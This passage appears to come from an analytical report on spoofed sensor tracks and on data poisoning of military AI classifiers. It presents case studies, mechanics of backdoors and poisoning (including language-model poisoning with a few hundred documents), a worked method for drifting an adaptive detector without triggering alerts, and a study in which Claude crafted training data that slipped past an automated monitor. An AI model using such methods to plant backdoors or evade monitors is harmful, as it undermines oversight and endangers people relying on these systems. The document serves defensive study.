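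Keeping the two numbers separate works better because different actions need different levels of confidence. If missing a real attack would be 1,000 times as bad as checking a track, and the check would allow the crew to stop the attack, checking is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack exceeds one in 1,000. If firing at a friendly aircraft would be as bad as missing an attack, firing makes sense only when that probability exceeds 50 per cent. A track with a 10 per cent probability of being an attack is therefore worth a quick check but not worth firing at.

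### Sending sensors to look, and telling the commander

Many systems can make that check by cueing, or directing another sensor to the place where the first one reported an object. A camera that shows empty sky where the radar shows a large aircraft may expose a spoof within seconds. But sensor time is limited. If each check takes five seconds, checking 100 doubtful tracks takes more than eight minutes, and a missile four minutes away would arrive before the checks were finished. An attacker could create many false tracks that look urgent to keep the sensors busy.

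Cueing can also produce false confirmation. Operators may set a cued sensor to accept weaker signals because they expect to find something. If the search area contains 20 patches of sky, each with a one in 100 chance of a stray detection, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will seem to confirm the track. A cued sensor's report is therefore weaker evidence than a detection by a sensor searching on its own.

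More detail is lost when software summarises the situation for senior commanders. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* describes a hypothetical crisis in the western Pacific. A maritime surveillance system combines satellite images, radar returns and radio emissions, then issues an alert that a fleet may be preparing to launch missiles. Other software moves missile defences and uses predictions to prepare options for striking first. Within minutes, political leaders receive a briefing with confidence scores and recommended responses.

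A confidence score in such a briefing usually measures how strongly the inputs support the conclusion, not whether the inputs are true, so the score could be high even if the radar returns were false but consistent. In Watson's example, a false alert could also have physical effects before anyone reads the briefing, because moving missile defences might alarm the other side and lead it to act in a way that seems to confirm the warning.

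### The false collision alerts at Reagan airport

Civil airliners carry a simple threat evaluator called the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It sends radio queries to nearby transponders and uses the replies to calculate the distance, closing speed and relative altitude of other aircraft. The lower of its two alert levels, a traffic advisory, warns pilots of a possible conflict, and the higher, a resolution advisory, instructs them to climb or descend. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts an air traffic controller's instructions.

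For about three hours on the morning of 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received alerts about an aircraft that nobody could see. A month earlier, an Army helicopter and an airliner had collided near the airport, killing 67 people. *Unknown Target*, a paper by Longo, Ratto and colleagues for a security conference in February 2026, reconstructs the March events from recordings of air traffic radio and from ADS-B data collected by public receivers. Longo had also worked on the ship-radar malware described earlier.

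The ADS-B data was useful because an aircraft that receives a resolution advisory broadcasts a message about it. If the supposed intruder has an older type of transponder, the message includes its altitude, distance and bearing. The researchers found 110 of these messages from eight aircraft. Crews on two other aircraft reported only traffic advisories. In a letter of 14 April, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), joined by the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, gave a slightly different count from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The count listed ten resolution advisories and three go-arounds, in which a crew abandons a landing, and included Coast Guard aircraft.

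All but four of the 110 messages put the intruder at 2,300 feet. Its median distance was about 370 metres. Crews reported receiving instructions to descend when they were only about 1,200 feet up. Conditions were clear enough for visual approaches, but the pilots saw no intruder and controllers had no matching radar return.

Longo and colleagues ruled out faulty equipment because airliners from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, showed the same behaviour. They drew a circle around each aircraft at the distance it had reported for the intruder. The circles would have met at one point if the source had been an ordinary stationary transponder, but they didn't. The intruder had either moved with each airliner or made itself appear closer than it was. A real aircraft at that distance should have been visible. A drone would have had to match the airliners' speed while holding the same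 altitude, and drones don't normally carry this equipment.

The researchers therefore favoured the explanation that a ground transmitter had falsified its distance. TCAS calculates distance from how long a reply takes, so a reply that arrives one microsecond early makes an aircraft seem 150 metres closer. In a shielded laboratory enclosure, their equipment made a false aircraft appear about 1.9 kilometres closer than the transmitter. The test shows that their explanation is physically possible, but not that anyone used this method in Washington.

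### Locating the transmitter

Longo and colleagues also developed software that estimates such a transmitter's position using only the messages that affected aircraft already broadcast. The software first removes bearings that disagree with most of the others, because TCAS measures direction poorly and about a third of the Washington bearings were outliers. It then generates 1,000 guesses at the transmitter's position. As each message arrives, it gives more weight to guesses that fit the reported bearing and distance, allowing for the possibility that the transmitter falsified its distance. The weighted guesses form a map of likely positions.

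In 300,000 simulated attacks, the median error ranged from 332 to 1,205 metres, depending on how much the transmitter could falsify its distance. The method assumes a single stationary transmitter, so the researchers also tested moving ones. The estimate's median area grew from about 5 square kilometres to 155. The larger area would show investigators that the assumption was probably wrong, so they would not search a small area in the wrong place.

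For the Washington alerts, the transmitter's most likely position was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, the restricted airspace around the vice president's residence. The researchers calculated that the restricted area scored 94.1 per cent as high as that position. This figure compares two places on the map and is not the probability that the transmitter was inside the area.

They argue that controllers could have had a useful location within an hour, since two encounters in the first 40 minutes narrowed the search to about 4.3 square kilometres. But that area is only a 33 per cent confidence region, so by the method's own estimate the transmitter was more likely to be outside it. The 95 per cent region would cover about 32 square kilometres, which would still help a search team.

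### Attack or counter-drone equipment?

Longo and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with a deliberate attack on TCAS, but the FAA attributed the alerts to U.S. government equipment. According to the House Transportation Committee Democrats, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the false alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA found that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the agreed limits and without notice.

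The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, had already publicly supported a similar account. FlightGlobal reports that at a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing counter-drone technology in the band TCAS uses, despite an FAA warning. Rocheleau confirmed this. According to Fortune (2025), Cruz said the agencies had caused the alerts "inadvertently".

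FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that the agency had not tested any drone system in the Washington area that day. The statement doesn't rule out operational use of the equipment, and the House Democrats asked whether the activation was a test or a response to a possible drone.

The FAA's account is more likely. It is based on direct measurements of the radio spectrum, and the researchers' location estimate points to an area where the Secret Service would have reason to operate such equipment. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that finding a transmitter doesn't identify who was responsible. They suggest that a foreign state might choose a site that would cast suspicion on the U.S. government, but present no evidence that one did.

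The two explanations also overlap, because counter-drone equipment could have produced the false replies the researchers describe. Random noise would be unlikely to give the same altitude in 106 of 110 messages, so the transmitter probably emitted some kind of regular signal. The public evidence doesn't show whether it was designed to imitate an aircraft or did so by accident.

Later official documents have added little. The Department of Homeland Security told congressional staff in April 2025 that it was investigating, but it appears not to have published a result. The House Oversight Committee's *The DCA Incident* (2025), a December report on military flights around the airport, covers the January collision and a helicopter incident in May, but not the March alerts. Shepardson (2026) returned to the subject for Reuters in February, in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights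 in 2025*, but still relied on the account from Cruz and the FAA.

### A simulated missile attack on a live display

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command, NORAD, showed a mass missile attack on the United States. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos prepared for President Carter, reports that the system automatically sent the warning to other command centres, as its designers intended. Staff at NORAD couldn't immediately tell that it was false, and began the procedures for a real attack.

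The military acted on the warning before anyone had established whether it was real. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command forces in a nuclear war, without the president on board. Robert Gates, a former White House official, later recounted that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call reporting 250 missiles and then another reporting 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when a third caller told him that other warning systems had detected nothing.

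Those other systems prevented a worse outcome. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some reports directly from the sensors, without passing through NORAD's faulty display. Within a minute, they could see that the warning didn't match those reports. Satellites that detect the heat of missile launches were working normally and showed no launches. Radars showed no missiles from submarines, although the display showed more than 200. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in his memo that officers had judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

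Investigators never established exactly what had happened, although press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and that human error, computer error or both could have caused it. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the main remedy, a site for developing and testing software away from the live system.

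Similar errors continued during that work. In March 1980, software matched a simulated target with a real one during a simulation at a radar site that was not yet operational, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). In June, a faulty chip put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the warning sensors again showed nothing unusual.

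Brown saw the November response as proof that people could override a computer's mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that officers might have acted more aggressively if the false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. His objection is strong, because the check worked only while the independent sensors detected no launches, and a real launch elsewhere could have seemed to confirm the false attack.

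### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a U.S. Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's radar had tracked a real aircraft, but the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The Patriot crew therefore saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them.

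The British board of inquiry found the classification rules too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so a descending aircraft could fit the rules. The crew received no reply to its IFF challenge, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning its pilots. The battery also lacked the codes for another IFF mode that might have identified the aircraft.

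Unlike NORAD's officers, who had other sensors to consult, the Patriot crew had almost nothing else to go on. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture and relied on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board noted that its training had focused on recognising threats and had covered little about spotting false alarms. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

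The problem is hard to solve just by telling crews to be more sceptical, because waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. A 2005 U.S. Defense Science Board review noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very rare classification error was likely to happen eventually. The review also found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software.

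### AI systems that recommend targets

Newer systems rank far more than radar tracks. The U.S. military started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff choose targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, which can take in satellite images, radar data, AIS reports and social media posts. Users can write rules that trigger alerts under certain conditions.

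A rule of that kind can pass a spoofed report directly upward. If an officer asks for an alert whenever a warship enters a certain area, a false AIS report of a warship there could trigger it, even though the rule is working as written. Requiring radar or a satellite to detect the ship as well would block many false reports, but would delay the alert for a real ship that only AIS had picked up.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a system that gives analysts a ranked list of targets. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. The analyst picks a target and the system suggests ways to strike it. The memo reports that Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's language model, and that U.S. forces have used AI decision support in operations against Iran. The memo lists spoofed sensor data and poisoned training data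 among the ways an enemy could mislead such a system.

Listing the sources is better than showing only a score because an analyst can check whether several entries come from the same radar, but checking takes time. If a system proposes 60 targets an hour and three officers split the reviews, each officer has three minutes per target. That may be enough to read the summary, but not to trace a track back through every fusion step.

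These systems are meant partly to reduce the number of people needed. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a U.S. Army War College study, cites the 18th Airborne Corps, where AI helped a fire support team of 20 do work that had required many more people during the Iraq War. Pfaff argues that people have moved from assembling the picture to interpreting it. People who assembled it by hand sometimes noticed that a report looked odd, and a smaller staff that receives only the finished picture has fewer chances to do so.

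Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, covers weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy, but not software that recommends targets to a person. They want the directive to require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage.

### Does human review catch false inputs?

Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, suggests that human review is an unreliable safeguard. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor simulated flight instruments. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, these students were more likely to miss it than students who had no aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions, although instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

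Experience with AI may help, but not steadily. In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, some with advice from AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short course that makes officers comfortable with a new system could therefore increase their trust faster than their ability to judge it.

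Neither experiment tested trained crews with spoofed tracks, and there appears to be no public study of how often Maven's users notice false data. Wood and colleagues, like Rosen and Anderson-Samways, warn about automation bias in military systems but don't measure it. The real cases suggest that access to independent evidence matters at least as much as a person's attitude to machines. Officers rejected NORAD's false attack warning because they could see the satellite and radar data. People were also in charge of the Patriot battery, but they had little to compare with the symbol on their screen. At Reagan airport, the rules required pilots to act first, because a real emergency would leave no time to check.

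A reviewer therefore needs information about how a track was ranked, as well as the option to approve or reject it. Pfaff recommends systems that keep uncertainty visible. For a ranked track, that could mean showing how many independent sensors detected the object, which sensors should have detected it but didn't, and how the rank would change without the most influential source. In the earlier example, only one radar supported the spoofed track, so removing that radar would take the track off the list and prompt a reviewer to look for other evidence.

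Militaries could measure whether such displays help by adding false tracks to exercises and recording how many the crews reject. They would also need to simulate surprise attacks that only one sensor detects, since a crew could reject every false track by distrusting everything unusual. And they would have to keep the exercise data out of live systems, because in 1979 test data entered NORAD's live warning system and caused a false alarm of a missile attack.

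## Poisoning the models that classify and rank tracks

A spoofed track usually does its harm while it is on the display. If the system archives the track, it can do harm again months later, when engineers train a new model on the archive. Attackers who poison training data exploit this delay, and the corrupted model then misclassifies or misranks accurate tracks. Comparing one of those tracks with radar would not reveal the error, because the fault is in the model.

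A classifier learns from examples. Each one pairs a track's features, such as speed, height and rate of turn, with a label, such as "airliner" or "drone". Training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The software has nothing else to check the labels against, so it treats wrong labels the same way as correct ones.

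### Indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Indiscriminate poisoning, such as swapping labels at random, makes a model worse at everything. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on one kind of object; it might, for example, classify cruise missiles as light aircraft but still recognise airliners and helicopters. A backdoor makes the model fail only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual pattern of speed changes. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning because the error depends on a condition that the attacker sets.

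Routine testing is much better at finding general damage than at finding a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack on models that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Flipping labels visibly lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. Backdoors worked on 97 to 100 per cent of inputs that contained the trigger, but accuracy on ordinary inputs never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points, even with a fifth of the data poisoned.

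*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes a form of targeted poisoning in which all the poisoned examples come from a class the model doesn't know but are labeled as one it does. For example, an attacker could add tracks of a secret drone to a training set and label them as birds, so that the model learns to classify the drone as a bird. The model's accuracy on existing test sets may not change, because none of them contains the drone. This attack is a particular concern for militaries because their adversaries keep introducing new equipment.

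An attacker with access to the finished model can insert a backdoor without poisoning its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a U.S. intelligence research programme, describes backdoors that attackers insert by changing the model's weights directly or by altering its structure. Cleaning the training data would not remove either kind.

### How live tracks return to training

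Models that process sensor data need regular retraining because the world they describe changes. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), a competition based on concerns at the European Space Operations Centre, makes this point about models that monitor satellites. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the model by altering data on its way to the ground or later on a server.

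The most obvious way to poison these models is through archived tracks. To do harm, a false track usually has to enter the training set with a misleading label, and cooperative reports make this easier. An AIS broadcast, for example, includes the type of ship. If engineers use that field as the label, anyone who broadcasts as a fishing vessel while behaving like a patrol boat can add patrol-boat behaviour to the training data under the label "fishing vessel".

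Operators' decisions are another source of labels, and an attacker can exploit them even if every decision is correct. Suppose a model ranks each type of alert by how often past alerts of that type were real threats, and 20 of the last 100 alerts of one type were real. An attacker then triggers 300 more with harmless flights, and operators rightly dismiss them all. The model's estimate falls from 20 per cent to 5, so the next real threat of that type is ranked lower.

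Mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. If a busy operator leaves a model's suggested identity unchanged, the archive may record it as a human judgement. The next model is then trained on that suggestion as if it were correct.

Some systems also adapt while running. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) describes software that learns the normal movements of ships from AIS and looks for exceptions, such as a ship that leaves its route, arrives late, enters a forbidden zone or comes close to another vessel. These detectors depend on ships being fairly predictable. If they also keep updating their model of normal movement, an attacker can change that model without altering a training file.

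### How repeated odd behaviour comes to look routine

Suppose a detector measures how far ships sail from the centre of a shipping lane. It keeps a moving average and updates it after each passage:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest distance

The detector raises an alert if a ship is more than 3 kilometres from the average distance from the lane, which starts at zero. A survey ship working near an undersea cable 10 kilometres from the lane triggers an alert on its first visit, but that visit also moves the average to 1 kilometre, and a second moves it to 1.9. If the ship returns every day and no other ships pass, it triggers 12 alerts. By the thirteenth day the average is about 7.2 kilometres, so the ship is within 3 kilometres of it and the detector raises no alert.

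Leaving any passage that triggers an alert out of the average would help, but the ship can get around this by staying 2.9 kilometres beyond the current average each day. Every passage then counts as normal and moves the average by 0.29 kilometres. After 25 days the average is 7.25 kilometres, and the ship can sail to the cable without ever triggering an alert. The same weakness lets a series of small errors pull a track away from a real aircraft, but in this case the change to the average remains after the ship has gone.

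Genuine traffic makes the attack harder. If nine ships in ten stay on the centre line and the attacker's ships make up the rest, the average settles only about 0.3 kilometres from the line. The attacker needs to supply roughly half the traffic before the average approaches 3 kilometres. At that point ordinary ships start to trigger alerts, the detector stops learning from them, and the drift speeds up. In a busy lane, the sudden increase in alerts about ordinary ships should reveal the attack, but a detector that models a single ship's habits or a quiet stretch of sea has much less genuine data to limit the drift.

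Many detectors learn both the average position of ships and how much positions vary. If 100 passages have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 kilometre, a limit of three standard deviations is 3 kilometres on either side. Adding ten passages at 3 kilometres on one side moves the limit on that side to about 4.1 kilometres. Each unusual passage therefore causes the detector to accept slightly more unusual ones.

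Designers can't simply switch off adaptation. If a new wind farm makes ships move 5 kilometres to one side, a detector that never updates will raise an alert for every ship. *Trojan Horse Hunt* notes that innocent changes, such as a new phase of a satellite's mission, can affect a model much as poisoning does. Designers may be unable to tell from the numbers alone whether someone intended the change.

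### Experiments on sensor data

No one appears to have published an experiment on poisoning a classifier of ship or aircraft tracks. The closest evidence comes from models that identify objects from images, sounds and other signals.

Dutch researchers Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) ran the most directly military of these tests in *AutoDetect*. They collected 1,456 online photographs of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, added a small coloured patch to some of the training images, and relabelled those images "military truck". In the field, an enemy could print such a patch and fix it to a tank. In *Mirage*, Parsons (2026) attacked models that find objects in lidar data, leaving all the labels correct so that a person checking them would find no error.

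Two other experiments concern signals that militaries also collect. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) tests a backdoor attack on a model that recognises how a radio signal carries its data, which can help to identify a transmitter. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, relabelled recordings of trucks as cars in a set of street sounds from Melbourne. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, put backdoors into software that detects network intruders, which is less closely related to tracking but which a military might use to protect a fusion system.

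| What the model identifies | Training data altered | Attack success | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles in photographs (Liezenga and colleagues) | 30% | 17–39% | F1 score fell from about 94 to 77–86 |
| The same vehicles | 40% | 35–52% | F1 score fell to 62–77 |
| Objects in lidar data (Parsons) | 0.5% | 73% on one model | Close to normal |
| Types of radio signal (*Physical Backdoor Attack*) | 5% | About 95% | Maintained |
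| Vehicle sounds (Dahme) | 0.5% | 95.7% | 87.6% accuracy, unchanged |
| Network intrusions (Spelter and colleagues) | As little as 0.001% | High | Near normal |

The F1 score, which combines missed objects and false detections into one number where 100 is perfect, fell so far in the military-vehicle test that the developers would probably have noticed. The poisoned models also misclassified many images that had no patch, sometimes as often as images that had one. The models had apparently learned general errors from the wrong labels, as well as a response to the patch. Liezenga and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of the patch and its success, and they point out that a real attacker would seldom be able to find a good setting by trial and error.

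Dahme's result, which looks far more alarming, comes from a training set with only about 182 trucks, so relabelling 48 of them corrupted more than a quarter of that class. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. At the highest poisoning rate, the paper reports 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contained. And if the original model recognised trucks well, misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by two to three points, yet accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. A model that labelled every example a car would have scored about 84 per cent.

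The paper's general argument is still sound. If trucks make up 3 per cent of a test set, a model that gets every truck wrong loses at most 3 points of overall accuracy, as long as it does as well as before on everything else. Missiles are much rarer than airliners in any archive of real air traffic. In a test set of 10,000 tracks with 20 missiles, a model that missed every missile could still be 99.8 per cent accurate.

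Radar images have received less attention. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) uses MSTAR, a public U.S. military collection of radar images of tanks and other ground vehicles. The researchers made the noise in the speckled background depend on the type of vehicle and left the vehicle itself unchanged. A model trained on such images could learn to identify vehicles by the background instead of by their appearance. The researchers' own model lets engineers measure how much information each part of an image contributes. On unpoisoned images, it reached 99.05 per cent accuracy and drew mainly on the centre, where the vehicle was. If the edges contributed as much as the centre, engineers would have good reason to inspect the training data.

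### What the research on language models adds

The percentages in the table may be a poor guide to how much data an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models, the largest about 20 times the size of the smallest. The training text included planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

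If the same holds for track classifiers, adding a million genuine tracks to an archive would not protect it from a few hundred false ones. Some of the sensor experiments also look more alike when compared by the number of poisoned records instead of the percentage. Thirty per cent of the military-vehicle photographs is at most 437 images, not far from the 250 documents. The comparison is loose, since a photograph and a document contain very different amounts of information, but it suggests the attack on military vehicles needed a large share partly because the collection was small.

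Clean data can make poisoning more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this mostly with language models in *Homeopathic Learning*, but their test on a small image classifier is closer to tracking. They added a white patch to a corner of 500 images of handwritten digits between 0 and 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained model classified 9.8 per cent of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although they had not poisoned any images of those digits. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of digits between 0 and 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

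This happens because the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. For example, if every poisoned track in an archive comes from one radar station and shows a drone labelled "bird", a model trained only on those tracks could learn either that slow, low objects are birds or that anything from that station is a bird. Correctly labelled drones from other stations rule out the first possibility but not the second, so the station becomes the trigger.

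Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the strength of the backdoor as a fraction of its maximum:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, if the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, to 1, if they differ only in lacking the trigger and the false behaviour. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3 per cent without clean data and about 76 per cent with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. Adding any amount of unrelated clean data leaves L at about 3 per cent.

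In a matching experiment with a language model, the success rate rose from zero to 72 per cent. The researchers chose their constants for illustration, so the similar figures don't confirm the formula. In the classifier experiment, the patch worked almost every time on digits between 0 and 4, with or without clean data. The clean data made the backdoor spread to other digits, but the backdoor existed without it.

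Screening each record before training may not help much against a patient attacker. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce training examples that an automated monitor would accept but that would teach a small experimental model to behave badly. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The equivalent in track data is movement that is unusual but possible. Claude had a large advantage because it could practise against the monitor. An outsider could rarely do that with a military filter, though an insider might.

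Other differences favour the defender of a track archive. Language models learn from the public web, where anyone can publish, while most military archives are closed, except to AIS and ADS-B reports. A trigger also has to survive the tracker, whose filter smooths out small, rapid changes in position. A pattern that an attacker puts into radar measurements may therefore disappear before the track reaches the classifier. Slower patterns, or a particular value in an identity field, would survive.

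### Poisoning as a weapon

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a U.S. Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. A poisoned model might fail to recognise American vehicles or misread the terrain. Conti proposes doing this under the covert-action law in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires the president to approve an operation and notify Congress. Intelligence agencies could then start poisoning a model in peacetime, long before an adversary used it in a war.

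Conti expects an insider, such as an engineer on the adversary's own project, to give the best chance of success, although recruiting one would be the hardest and riskiest method. Poisoning a model takes fewer resources than finding the poisoning. It could be useful even if the adversary became suspicious, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human methods.

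Much of the case against the idea comes from Conti's own article. The United States is itself exposed to retaliation because its military uses open, commercial and foreign data. An adversary might keep using a damaged system, kill civilians with it, and blame Washington. Conti also concedes that poisoning can't "ensure misidentification", only make it more likely. The Dutch experiment supports that caution, since its results varied widely even though the researchers controlled the model, the data and the patch.

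The legal argument is weakest on civilian harm. Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict doesn't bind covert operations in peacetime, but wants planners to follow its principles anyway. They would attack only military systems, weigh the likely harm to civilians, and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Restricting triggers this way would be hard because the attacker can't control where the adversary will use the model or what data its engineers will add later, and Clarke and colleagues' results show that later data can change what a model learns from the poison. Conti also doesn't discuss perfidy, the ban on killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to have protected status. A backdoor that made an armed vehicle look civilian to a targeting system might raise that question, and could lead the enemy to stop trusting the "civilian" label.

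Poisoning does even more harm to civilians if the target is data that everyone shares. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that military reliance on AI to analyze large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible strategy, which could have profound consequences for civilian users. For example, a navy that filled AIS with false tracks to mislead an enemy's model would also mislead rescue services, insurers and the merchant ships that use AIS to avoid collisions. The case for poisoning is therefore more plausible for a closed military dataset than for a public feed, but a closed dataset is also much harder to reach.

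Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, includes poisoned training data among the ways to attack the alliance's AI, though she thinks such weaknesses are not new in kind. She warns that as these systems grow more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to tell from an ordinary failure. A government might therefore miss a real attack, or blame an enemy for a fault its own engineers introduced.

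### Protecting the training data

Data lineage, which documents a training set's provenance, makes unauthorised changes visible. Dahme proposes giving every record a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the track or its label. Software combines the hashes in pairs and repeats the process with the results, forming a Merkle tree, until a single code represents the whole set. A trusted person signs this final code, and the training software recalculates it before training starts. If one label among 10,000 has changed, the recalculated code doesn't match the signed one and training stops.

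A signature protects data only against changes made after signing, so the Merkle tree will preserve a track that was already spoofed when it arrived. Lineage still helps because it records the source. If investigators later discover that a coastal receiver was passing on false reports, engineers can find and remove every record it supplied, then retrain the model.

A delay before retraining gives investigators time to make such discoveries. Engineers could, for example, hold new tracks for three months and exclude those from periods of known navigation interference. During the worst weeks of interference around Hormuz, this would have kept many false positions out of a model of normal shipping. However, the model would also take three months longer to learn about a new type of drone, so a military may need a faster route for a small number of examples that experts have checked by hand.

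Frozen reference sets catch gradual drift. Engineers put aside a set of trusted tracks, never train on it, and test every new version of the model against it. They need separate results for each class, because overall accuracy can hide a model's failure on a rare one. The set also needs enough examples of each rare class to make those results meaningful. An adaptive detector can also keep a frozen copy of its original average and compare it with the current one. In the shipping-lane example, a warning set to appear when the two averages differed by more than 2 kilometres would have appeared after seven days, well before the ship reached the cable. A person would then have to decide whether shipping had really changed, and update the reference if it had.

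A reference set won't reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger. Liezenga and colleagues therefore built a tool that searches the training images. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds an artificial patch badly, so the tool looks for small areas with unusually large errors. On the military-vehicle images, it gave a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 94 per cent of the time. In the main test it searched areas exactly the size of the patch, which may have improved this result. The tool can't detect an attack that changes only labels, because those images look normal.

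Other methods test the finished model. Yang and colleagues' method checks for signs that a model has learned a hidden class. It doesn't require the training data, so a military can use it on models bought from a contractor. Spelter and colleagues compare a suspect model with a simplified baseline trained to imitate it, and look for inputs that make the two behave differently. If a test reveals a backdoor, engineers can clean the data or remove the parts of the network that respond to the trigger. Scott Pleasants, a U.S. Army Reserve captain, writes in *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that militaries rarely use such tests in operations, though he cites no survey. He wants suppliers to document the chain of custody for weights as well as data, which would also help against backdoors that were not introduced through training data.

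Given Clarke and colleagues' findings, engineers should test the model trained on the main archive and the new tracks together. A batch of tracks may seem harmless in a trial model trained on that batch alone, then produce a backdoor when engineers add it to the archive. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify the source before combining data, although they haven't tested this. For tracks, that would mean keeping the radar station's name in the lineage record but out of the classifier's inputs, so that the name couldn't become a trigger.

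If a test finds a backdoor, training the model on more clean data is a slow and unreliable way to remove it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, this weakened the backdoors only gradually, and at rates that depended on how the poisoned data had entered training. Restoring an earlier version of the model is quicker, provided engineers have kept one from before the poisoned records arrived and can tell from the lineage when that was.

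## Documented cases at sea and in air defence

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulations and laboratories. The best-documented false tracks outside those settings come from public AIS and ADS-B feeds, whose data anyone can examine afterwards. There is less evidence about military systems, and most of it comes from trade magazines and soldiers' accounts.

### The false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021

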